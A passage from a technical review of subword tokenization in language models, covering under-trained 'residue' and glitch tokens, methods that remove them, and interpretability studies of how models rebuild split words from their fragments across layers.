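| Qwen | 94,376 | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72,281 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| o200k_base (GPT-4o, gpt-oss) | 128,856 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3 | 98,102 | 13.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 150,426 | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The last three tokenizers use the tiktoken thresholds, so the figures don't establish that Gemma 3 has twice as many residues as Qwen. Some of the flagged tokens may also be frequent in languages or kinds of text that the English web corpus lacks. That can't explain most of the result, because the figure for the English-only tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an older open model, was 9.1%.

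A more important caveat is that the ratio is relative. A token with a ratio of 0.2 that BPE produced ten million times still occurs two million times by itself, which is plenty for training. Many flagged tokens also appear to be in regular use. In the same study's benchmarks, 81% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, contain at least one when split with Qwen's tokenizer. So these percentages are better read as an upper limit on the share of tokens that lack training because of merging.

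### What happens when the residues go

LiteToken removes residues from a finished tokenizer without retraining the model. When the original tokenizer produces a residue, LiteToken undoes the merges that formed it until only permitted tokens remain, then merges the pieces again without residues. Qwen's tokenizer splits "democratically" into \_democr + atically, both of which are residues. Undoing the merges gives \_dem + oc + r + atic + ally, and merging again gives \_democratic + ally. In the same way, \_cor + ruptions becomes \_corruption + s. The new splits use no more tokens than the old ones and fall on morpheme boundaries. LiteToken also deletes the residues' output vectors so that the model can't generate them. It doesn't merge again during generation, since that could change tokens the model has already processed.

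If residues do harm, it should be easiest to see in noisy text, where they turn up more often. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and altered each one so that a residue would appear. An extra letter turns "assembly" into "asssembly", for example, which splits into "ass" and "sembly". They then scored the answers of two Qwen3 models by their word overlap with the correct answers:

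| Model | Tokenizer | Score on altered questions | Drop from clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | original | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | LiteToken | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | original | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | LiteToken | 83.30 | 0.29 |

LiteToken raised scores on altered questions by only 0.5 and 0.18 points. Adding the drops back to these scores implies that its scores on clean questions were up to half a point lower than the original tokenizer's, which accounts for much of the narrowing in the drop from clean to altered questions. Standard benchmark scores also fell slightly, with Qwen3-8B going from 0.833 to 0.829 on a reading test and from 93.71% to 93.56% accuracy on GSM8K.

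These results suggest that residues do little harm in current models, even in text designed to contain them. They also suggest that the models had learned something useful about the flagged tokens, since removing those tokens made clean text slightly harder to predict. The experiment can't show how a model trained without residues from the start would perform.

### Leaving residues out from the start

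Two earlier methods, both from 2024, remove residues while building the vocabulary to make room for more useful tokens. After every merge, Scaffold-BPE checks both parts of the new token. If either part now occurs less often by itself than the next pair waiting to merge, Scaffold-BPE removes that part from the vocabulary, though it can return later. The encoder still uses the removed tokens to build longer ones, and splits any that remain at the end. "Arizona" still becomes one token, while "zona" by itself becomes zon + a. Scaffold-BPE classified about 6% of a 32,000-token vocabulary as residues.

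Lian and colleagues trained models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either ordinary BPE or Scaffold-BPE. The Scaffold-BPE models did better on all seven common-sense tests at every size. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 38.0% on OpenBookQA and from 60.6% to 61.2% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it rose from 15.6% to 18.9%. The advantage remained when two 468-million-parameter models were trained on the same amount of text instead of the same number of tokens.

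Gains this large are surprising, because the two tokenizers encode ordinary text almost equally well, at 3.879 and 3.889 bytes per token. The paper describes only one model per tokenizer in each setting, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gap. But the improvement appeared at every model size and with larger vocabularies, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. If the effect is real, it could come as much from the replacement tokens as from the missing residues. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the replacements occurred on average 76% more often than the tokens they replaced.

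Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, proposed a similar method called Picky BPE. When the program merges tokens $a$ and $b$, it computes how much of each token's use the merge accounts for. For $a$ this is

$$\frac{\text{count}(ab)}{\text{count}(a)},$$

with both counts taken just before the merge. If the result reaches a threshold such as 0.9, the program removes the token. "Entucky" goes as soon as "Kentucky" exists, because it almost never occurs anywhere else. "Ould" takes longer, since three common tokens contain it and the program has to build all of them first. Other tokens that Picky BPE removed include "\_Chicag" and "omenclature", and among the new ones were complete words such as "\_renovated" and "\_overcoat".

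Picky BPE made little difference to translation quality. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and a threshold of 0.9, the BLEU score rose from 19.4 to 19.9 for German to Estonian but fell from 16.9 to 15.8 for Ukrainian to Estonian, and both changes are within the margin of error. COMET, another measure of translation quality, improved slightly in several settings. The models were small, and Chizhov and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test a large language model. Of Picky BPE, LiteToken and Scaffold-BPE, only Scaffold-BPE had a sizeable benefit.

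Changing the algorithm might also help. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) cites Bostrom and Durrett's finding that both BPE and unigram vocabularies contain a "dead zone" of rarely used tokens, which makes up a larger share of the BPE vocabulary. The unigram method's pruning therefore leaves some of these tokens in.

### Finding under-trained tokens in a finished model

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't count how often each token appeared in it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to estimate this from the model's weights. The title refers to "\_SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary known for causing bizarre output. People often call such tokens "glitch tokens".

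The method relies on a difference between input embeddings and output vectors. An input embedding gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the input. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the embedding of a token that never occurs shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting value, which is usually small as well.

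Output vectors change at every position in the text, because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time. For the softmax formula given earlier, the update to the output vector $u_t$ is

$$\Delta u_t = \eta\,(y_t - p(t))\,h,$$

where $h$ is the model's final internal vector and $y_t$ is 1 if $t$ really is the next token and 0 otherwise. When $t$ is correct, its output vector moves towards $h$. Everywhere else it moves slightly away. A token that never occurs only ever moves away, and since all such tokens get nearly the same pushes, their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction.

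To find that direction, Land and Bartolo averaged the output vectors of tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as placeholders that the developers had reserved for later use. They then measured how far the output vector of each other token pointed from this average, using cosine distance:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_t \rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

A token is suspect if its $d_t$ is small. Models that use one embedding table for both input and output need this measure. For other models, Land and Bartolo mainly used the length of the input embedding. They tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

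The estimates hold up well where they can be checked. For OLMo, an open model whose training counts are available, they tracked the real counts from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. The 2% cutoff also missed few tokens. It found 175 confirmed tokens in OLMo, and testing nearly the whole vocabulary found only 191.

Very common tokens can also have short input embeddings. Chizhov and colleagues plotted embedding length against token frequency in one of their translation models and found short vectors among both rare and very common tokens. Most of the tokens that Picky BPE removed were rare. The researchers suggest that the very common tokens occur in so many contexts that their vectors become less specific. That would fit the weighted average above, in which ideals that point in different directions partly cancel, but they didn't test this explanation.

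In most models, Land and Bartolo confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. This is far below LiteToken's 4% to 10%, partly because their test is much stricter and covers only the top 2% of suspects. Merging explains some of the confirmed tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "\_TheNitrome", left over from "\_TheNitromeFan", and Llama 2's includes "\_gepublic", left over from the Dutch word *gepubliceerd*, "published". Many others are unrelated to merging, including reserved tokens, byte values that never occur in valid text, and fragments of usernames. Several of the long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for computer code, came from one document in the tokenizer's training data that used "lorem ipsum" filler text as a variable name.

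Training data seems to matter more than merging. GPT-NeoX 20B, which trained on the same data as its tokenizer, had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo used essentially the same tokenizer with different training data and had 178 in the standard test. GPT-2 XL had 67, while GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200. A token can therefore be well trained in one model and nearly untrained in another, even when both models split every word identically.

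*MUTANT* (2025) applied the same idea to two 1-billion-parameter models whose tokenizers shared 90% of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the remaining 10% with ordinary BPE tokens and the other with tokens that span several words. The model with multi-word tokens had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of unused dummy tokens. This suggests that many under-trained tokens are created late in BPE training, when the algorithm merges rare strings.

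### Newer models

Recent models still have under-trained tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports about 936 tokens with very short embeddings in gpt-oss, just under 0.5% of the vocabulary. These were reserved tokens and unused bytes, which never appear in ordinary text. But GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, also failed on at least one real string. When asked to repeat a word written in Cyrillic, it answered with a Malayalam word for "people".

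The figures in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) look much worse. The researchers asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, 11.9% of the tokens in Qwen3.8-27B were glitches, 13.2% in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 13.8% and 18.4% in two versions of Gemma 4. *GlitchPatch* also cites user reports of similar behaviour in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

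A model can be well trained on a token and still miscount its letters, because it receives the token as a single number, so these figures don't mean that a tenth or more of the vocabulary is under-trained. The failure rate also differed with model size. Llama 3.1 failed on 17.2% of its tokens with 8 billion parameters but only 12.4% with 70 billion, although both versions use the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's stricter test confirmed only 556 tokens, or 0.4%, as under-trained in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

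Some of the failures seem to come from the token's own vector. When Tang and colleagues replaced a glitch token with the two tokens that had merged to form it, leaving the model and the text unchanged, 38% to 44% of the glitches disappeared in the three models where they tried this. Searching for the best replacement for each token fixed 85% on average across all ten models. Smaller pieces naturally make spelling and counting easier, but the replacements also helped with more practical tasks. Average accuracy at answering questions about names, copying text and completing code identifiers rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

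Removing a bad token from the tokenizer can make other words fail. "Rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that creates it, "Infrastructure" was split into three tokens and began to fail the tests. Across the vocabulary, deleting such merges created more glitches than it fixed.

### Do the host words have anything in common?

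Under-trained tokens are a small problem for most ordinary rare words, because a token that was very rare in training will also be very rare in similar text later. Shared fragments are common, so the effect of the other words that contain them on their vectors matters more. If the words containing a fragment were no more alike than words picked at random, 99.8% of the updates in the earlier example would contribute nothing specific to the rare word's meaning.

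Haslett and Cai tested this on the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 41 languages. For each tokenizer and language, they compared three sets of 100,000 word pairs:

- Pairs that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", which share "\_bat" in GPT-4.
- Pairs that share a string of the same length as a token, such as "baton" and "glutton", which share "ton".
- Random pairs, such as "baton" and "dog".

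Haslett and Cai included pairs with shared strings because words with similar spellings often have related meanings, however they are split. To create these pairs, they shuffled the token lengths within each word and applied them to another word of the same total length. For example, GPT-4 splits "giraffes" into gir + aff + es, with lengths of 3, 3 and 2. Shuffled to 3, 2 and 3, these lengths would split "cheetahs" into che + et + ahs. The resulting pieces are as long as real tokens, but they are chosen without regard to how frequent each string is.

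They measured how similar the words in each pair are in meaning with fastText and word2vec, two older methods that give every word a vector based on the contexts it appears in. They avoided the GPT models' own embeddings because averaging a split word's token embeddings would automatically make any two words with a shared token look alike. FastText has a milder version of this problem because it builds its vectors partly from strings of letters. Word2vec doesn't use those strings, so it serves as a check on the fastText results.

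With all three tokenizers, pairs that shared a token were more similar than random pairs and pairs that shared a string of equal length. Averaged over the tokenizers and the 40 languages other than English, their similarity was 1.52 times that of random pairs when measured with fastText and 1.57 times when measured with word2vec. Compared with pairs that shared a string of equal length, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.08. Human ratings of word pairs in 13 languages showed a difference in the same direction, though few of those pairs shared a token.

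For Tagalog with GPT-4's tokenizer, random word pairs scored 0.135 on fastText's similarity scale, where identical vectors score 1. Pairs with a shared string scored 0.178, and pairs with a shared token scored 0.201. About two thirds of the improvement over random pairs came from shared spelling of any kind, and only a third from BPE's choice of strings. Even the highest score is low, so two words that share a token are often unrelated.

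Shared morphemes account for part of the effect, since pairs that shared a token were also more likely to share a morpheme. But Haslett and Cai found that even among pairs with no shared morpheme, those that shared a token were more similar than those that didn't. They suggest that tokens also reflect historical links, such as the one between "purse" and "bursary". The program that identified the morphemes may also have missed some.

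The results were much weaker outside the Latin alphabet. With GPT-2's tokenizer, shared tokens outperformed shared strings of equal length only in the 26 languages that use Latin letters. With GPT-4's, they did so in up to 30 languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic letters. With GPT-4o's larger vocabulary, only Greek and Japanese still showed no clear advantage under fastText, while Greek, Japanese, Chinese and Korean showed none under word2vec. Across all the languages, similarity relative to random pairs rose by about 0.5 from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, probably because longer tokens are more specific.

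Very short tokens can carry meaning. The Chinese characters for "suffer" and "dig" share a GPT-4 token that covers two of each character's three bytes. The shared bytes reflect the component for "hand", which both characters contain and which is common in verbs.

Haslett and Cai also looked for signs that GPT-4 benefits from informative tokens, using its scores on a general knowledge test in 26 languages other than English. In languages with a lot of text online, it made little difference how informative the tokens were. In languages with little text, GPT-4 did better where tokens were more informative. Afrikaans makes up less than 0.01% of a large web crawl, yet GPT-4 scored higher in it than in Chinese or Russian. But Afrikaans is closely related to English, and GPT-4 may have transferred what it learned in English to Afrikaans. Haslett and Cai call this evidence only suggestive.

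The study has two limits that matter for rare words. It used only the 50,000 most frequent words in each language, partly because fastText and word2vec are unreliable for rarer ones. It also gave every host word equal weight, whereas training weights them by frequency. A fragment with twenty closely related hosts and one very common unrelated host could do well in this comparison even if its embedding mostly reflected the common word. The results show that a fragment's hosts tend to have a little more in common than chance would predict, which gives the model something to learn from. For a particular rare word, the fragment's vector may still contain very little about the word's meaning, and the rest has to come from the neighbouring fragments and the context.

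## How a model rebuilds a word from its fragments

A left-to-right model can finish detokenization only at a word's last fragment, so researchers mostly study the internal vector at that position. They look for the layer where this vector starts to represent the whole word, and for the parts of the model that produce that representation.

### Reading a word from its last fragment

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether a model's internal vectors differ between real words and strings that only look like words. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, splits into two to four tokens. They then made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled the vector at each string's last token as word or nonword, based on the four most similar vectors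 with known labels. It did little better than guessing in the first layers, but was right 89% of the time by layer 13. On the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%. The signal therefore seems to depend on the word being complete, and not just on tokens that often occur together.

Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. They took words that have their own token and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they looked for the input embedding that best matched the vector at the last fragment. By layer 15, the best match was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words were the best match in at least one layer. With misspellings such as "develpoment", which also break a word into unfamiliar pieces, the vector matched the correct word about 40% of the time at the best single layer and 66%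 in at least one layer.

A word that the tokenizer always splits has no embedding to match, so the researchers took the vector at its last fragment and inserted it in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. If the model then wrote "unhappiness", all three of its tokens must have been recoverable from that one vector. Most words became readable after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. The best single layers, 5 to 7, gave the right word in 64% of cases, and 77.4% of the words were readable in at least one layer.

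Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" much larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary, and they then used the recovered vectors to add words to that vocabulary. They suggest that the unreadable 22.6% may be missing from the lexicon, but this figure is better read as an upper limit on the missing share. The model may have assembled some of those words in a form that it can use in a sentence but can't repeat when the vector is fed in at the input layer, where no such vector appeared in training.

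They also looked for the parts of the model that combine the fragments. In layers 1 and 2, the last fragment of a two-token word attends more strongly to the fragment before it than a whole word does to the word before it. In layers 3 to 17, it attends less strongly than a whole word does. This suggests that the model gathers information from the earlier fragments in the first two layers and mostly stops attending to them after that.

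The feed-forward networks seem to supply the rest. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into eat + ing and found the layers, about 5% of the total, where the feed-forward update at "ing" matched the embedding of "eating". Deleting those updates cut the share of words recovered from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates made almost no difference. This test is a little circular, since it removes the updates that look like the word and then checks whether the vector still looks like the word. In a second test that avoids this problem, they split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. It answered correctly 88% of the time with no deletions, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after deletions of the updates that matched the country's name. The model evidently uses these updates to answer.

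### Fragments fade as the word forms

If the vector at the last fragment comes to represent the whole word, it may stop representing the fragment. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They started from the word "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into \_n + ort + he + astern, none of which is "north" or "east". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply an internal vector by one learned matrix, to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it.

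At the last fragment of a split word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, both for that fragment and for the ones before it. Other tokens showed no such drop. The result held for about 80,000 last fragments from 500 Wikipedia articles. It also held for multi-word names, such as "Star Wars", where the probes' accuracy for both words dropped at the position of "Wars" but not at the position of "Star".

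Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure", which is probably too strong a word. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model could write out all of a word's tokens from a single vector taken from layers 5 to 7, where much of the drop has already happened. The fragments' identities must still be recoverable from that vector, even if a linear probe can no longer find them. The positions of the earlier fragments also keep their own vectors, which later tokens can still attend to.

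The effect is too unreliable to show whether a model has assembled a particular word. Feucht and colleagues scored each sequence of tokens by comparing the probes' results at layers 1 and 9. The score rose if the probes became worse at identifying tokens inside the sequence, and fell if they became worse at identifying tokens outside it. They then used the highest scores to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into units. With Llama 2, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences recovered were split words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the split words in the text. With Llama 3, only 5% of the recovered sequences were split words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, perhaps because Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large and splits fewer words.

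### The same word, split and unsplit

The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they took words with a token of their own and split them artificially, which gives every split word an unsplit version for comparison. Their main model was again Llama 2 7B, with a pool of 8,933 words. They measure success by what they call canonicity, the cosine similarity between two internal vectors near the top of the model:

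$$c = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert}.$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ is the vector at the last fragment and $h_{\text{whole}}$ is the vector at the unsplit token. Both come from the second-to-last layer, because the last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

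Splits with higher canonicity also change the model's next-token prediction less often. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

The successful splits are often not the ones a linguist would choose. After \_ad + vanced, the model predicts much the same continuations as after "advanced", such as "technology". After \_advance + d, which leaves the verb intact, it predicts "raft" and "iet". It seems to have read the "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet". Several other words show the same pattern:

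| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | \_sh + own | 0.96 | \_show + n | 0.29 |
| median | \_med + ian | 0.92 | \_media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | \_g + ender | 0.98 | \_ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | \_c + ried | 0.92 | \_cr + ied | 0.29 |

Busigin and Pinter chose these words from those with the largest gap between their best and worst splits, so typical differences are smaller. But the examples suggest that an ambiguous last fragment can do more harm than a misplaced break. A single "d" or "n" can begin or end thousands of words, while "vanced" fits very few. Training may also contribute. The tokenizer always turns "advanced" into one token, so the model has hardly ever seen "\_advance" followed by a "d" that belongs to it. Given its training text, a new word may have been a reasonable guess.

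### Attention carries the first fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it

To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of splits that share one fragment, where one split succeeds and the other fails. For example, \_po + or has a canonicity of 0.91, but \_err + or has only 0.48, even though "err" is related to "error". The last fragment is the same in both, so the difference must come from what the first fragment contributes.

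They then used activation patching. They ran the model on both splits, copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run, and let the failed run continue. If the copied output carries the important information, the model should end up with a vector for "poor" even though its input was \_err + or. They report how much of the gap between the two runs the copy closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

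In one check on pairs like this, the average similarity to the word in the successful run ("poor" in this example) was 0.44 for the failed run, 0.91 for the successful run and 0.69 for the patched run. The copy therefore closed 0.25 of the 0.47 gap, or 53%.

That result came from copying the attention output at the last fragment in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero). No other component had such a large effect at any layer. As a control, the researchers copied the attention output from an unrelated word, which closed only 8% of the gap. They also tried the procedure on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both cases, it closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 attention also moves information between words, but its effect is about eight times as large within a split word.

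Pairs of splits with the same first fragment show what the feed-forward network does. The split \_fo + lder succeeds with a canonicity of 0.94, while \_fo + od fails with 0.51. The attention output in layer 1 is nearly identical in the two runs, and copying it closes only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward network closes 53%. (This figure and the earlier 53% come from different sets of pairs, so they aren't shares of one total.) Attention thus brings information about the first fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last fragment's own vector.

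Copying either output also changed the model's next-token predictions. For pairs like \_po + or and \_err + or, the patched run's most likely next token matched the one after the unsplit word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5% without the patch. The match rate for successful splits was 60.4%.

Attention carries only a small signal, most of which comes from three attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Together, these three heads close 39% of the gap. Their output vectors point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. The model still has to build the rest of the word's representation after this stage.

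Kaplan and colleagues could not read most words until several layers after layer 1, but their method works only once the vector already resembles the finished word or can stand in for it in a prompt. Patching can detect information that later layers have yet to process. When Busigin and Pinter copied the entire vector at the last fragment after layer 2, the remaining layers processed it well enough to close 80% of the gap. Layer 1 doesn't rebuild the word alone. Deleting its feed-forward output lowered average canonicity only from 0.95 to 0.78, and deleting the output of layer 0 did similar damage.

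The two studies also disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues say it retrieves the word from the inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter multiplied its output in layer 1 by factors between 0 and 4, and found that canonicity rose smoothly up to a factor of 1 and then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump. Their argument is not very convincing, because the factor changes only how much of the output the model adds, so a retrieved vector would probably give a smooth curve too. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that it can combine several stored vectors from more than one layer, so the two accounts may be closer than they sound.

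### Longer words go through intermediate pieces

A model needs more layers to rebuild a word from more fragments, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion. Busigin and Pinter took words that have their own token and split them into as many as six fragments, for example \_part + ic + ipa + tion. They paired these with words that differed only in the first fragment, such as \_ant + ic + ipa + tion. Llama 2 closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two fragments, by layer 5 for three, and by layer 6 for six.

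The middle fragments help by passing information along. When the researchers replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, canonicity at the last fragment fell by up to 9% for three-fragment words and 21% for five-fragment words. Each position mattered most about one layer later than the position before it, as if the information about the first fragment moved through the word step by step. In five-fragment words, replacing all the middle positions together caused 1.6 times the total loss from replacing them one at a time, so the other middle fragments seem to partly compensate when one fails.

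The vector at a middle fragment can itself represent a word or part of a word. Mehta and colleagues applied the repetition method to every fragment, instead of just the last, in Qwen3. The model's tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into L + ay + la. The model could already repeat "Lay" from the first-layer vector at "ay", while "Layla" became readable at "la" in the fifth layer. They call this "subword detokenization" and found it in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

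The model may therefore represent a misleading word before it represents the right one. "Lay" is unrelated to "Layla", so later layers have to replace it. Mehta and colleagues don't test whether these misleading intermediate words make errors more likely.

### Positional encoding sets the depth

Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families and found both stages in all of them. The number of layers varied a lot, however, and it went with how each model represents the order of its tokens, its positional encoding:

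- Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens.
- ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance.
- Learned absolute encoding adds a separate learned vector for position 1, position 2 and so on to the token's embedding. The model has to work out distances for itself.

The table gives the first layer at which copying the vector at the last fragment closed at least 80% of the gap:

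| Encoding | Models | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-J 6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Model size, depth, tokenizer and training data don't divide the models in this way. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and trained on the same text, but GPT-J rebuilds the word at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. GPT-J is also several times larger, but the smallest rotary model, with 410 million parameters, needs only three layers. The pattern is clean for such a mixed group, but it is a correlation among twelve existing models. Nobody in the study trained two models that differed only in their positional encoding.

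Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding lets an attention head pick out the preceding token in a single step, while a model with learned positions first has to compute which token that is. They haven't tested this, and Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found something that complicates it. They analysed the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, which uses learned positions, from its weights alone, without running any text through it. Leaving out a scaling factor, they divide the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ into parts:

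$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{e_i W e_j^{\top}}_{\text{tokens}} + \underbrace{p_i W p_j^{\top} + b\,p_j^{\top}}_{\text{positions}} + \text{other terms},$$

where $e$ is a token's embedding, $p$ a position's embedding, and $W$ and $b$ come from the attention head's weights.

The token part already gives higher scores to pairs that form a word. In one head, the token that scores highest for "iens" out of a vocabulary of 50,257 is "\_sap", making "sapiens", and the next is "Al", making "Aliens". The position part has one term that rises steadily towards the current position and another that rises and falls in waves. Together they put most of the attention on the closest tokens.

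So GPT-2 has much of what it needs for detokenization in its first layer, even though its larger versions took seven layers to reach 80% for two-fragment words. A general preference for nearby tokens may not be precise enough to single out the token directly before. Kamoda and colleagues also note that their analysis doesn't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are separate words.

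### Differences between model families

The same two stages can still produce different kinds of vectors. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested six models from five families on 3,432 English words that have their own token but can also be split in two, such as "limit" (li + mit). They ran each half through the model separately and added the two vectors. They learned one rotation that brought these sums closest to the vectors of the unsplit words, then checked on new words whether the vector nearest each rotated sum was that of the correct word.

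The models fell into three groups. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sums led to the right word with high accuracy at nearly every layer. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, accuracy was high in the early layers but dropped in the later ones. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was moderate at the embedding layer and close to zero after that. The base versions, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, showed the same three patterns, so the differences must arise in the main phase of training. Peng and colleagues suspect the mix of training data, but developers haven't published enough about it to check.

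When the halves go through the model separately, neither can attend to the other, so no detokenization can take place. The test therefore measures only how much of a word's vector is already in its parts. When Peng and colleagues ran both halves together, the Llama models also scored highly in their middle layers. Llama may depend more on seeing the fragments side by side, as they appear in real text.

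Words made of several morphemes, such as "prepared" or "hotpot", did better than simple words such as "dog" in all six models. Adding up the parts therefore gets closer to the right answer for compositional terms, whose meaning comes from their parts. But the splits in the test didn't have to follow the morphemes; one split of "numeric" was n + umeric.

Researchers may be able to recover a word from a model's internal vectors even if the model doesn't use those vectors well. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues split text into single characters, gave it to three models, and counted how many of the original tokens they could recover from the internal vectors. On a set of school science questions, they recovered up to 96.8% of the tokens from Gemma 2 9B, 69.9% from Llama 3.2 3B and 53.8% from Qwen2.5 7B.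 Yet Qwen's accuracy on the questions fell by only 2.3 percentage points compared with normal text, while Llama's fell by 35.8. Within a model family, the two measures agreed more closely, and larger models did better on both.

Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between characters that belong to the same token. Accuracy fell greatly when they blocked it from the early layers onwards, but much less when they blocked it only in later layers. This agrees with the other studies about when the model gathers the pieces. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover, most of all in Qwen, where the share recovered fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more.

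### Words with no token of their own

Since so much happens in the first few layers, it should be possible to tell early whether the model will assemble a word correctly. Busigin and Pinter tested this in Llama 2, using the vector at the word's last fragment after layer 2. They averaged the vectors for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and for the fifth with the lowest, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The further a new split's vector lies along that direction, the more likely the model is to assemble the word correctly.

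They report the probe's accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.94 for splits on their own and 0.97 for splits in Wikipedia sentences. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for splits on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for splits in sentences. Leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier, so a probe that had to judge every word would do worse.

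A working probe of this kind could detect a badly assembled word before the model writes anything. But Busigin and Pinter could build and test both the probe and their account of the mechanism only on words that have their own token. A rare word that the tokenizer always splits has no unsplit version, so its canonicity is undefined. They say detokenization probably matters most for technical terms and proper names, but leave open whether it works the same way for those words.

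Rebuilding a naturally split word could be easier than rebuilding an artificially split one, because its fragments have appeared together in training, whereas \_advance + d almost never has. But it could also be harder. The word "advanced" appears often in training and the model has a well-trained vector for it, so the artificial splits test only whether the model can recover a word it has already learned.

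The direct evidence on rare words is thin, but it suggests that models fail more often to rebuild them. Many of the real words that Kaplan and colleagues' classifier mistook for nonwords were rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". Mehta and colleagues recovered a smaller share of words when they drew them from a larger collection of text, and they thought this was because the larger collection had more rare words. Neither result separates the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity.

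## How well split words keep their meaning

To show that splitting harms a word's meaning, a test has to rule out rarity as the cause, either by comparing words of similar frequency or by changing only how a word is split. Most tests so far have used BERT and similar models from 2018 to 2020, which are very small by today's standards.

### Rare words in BERT

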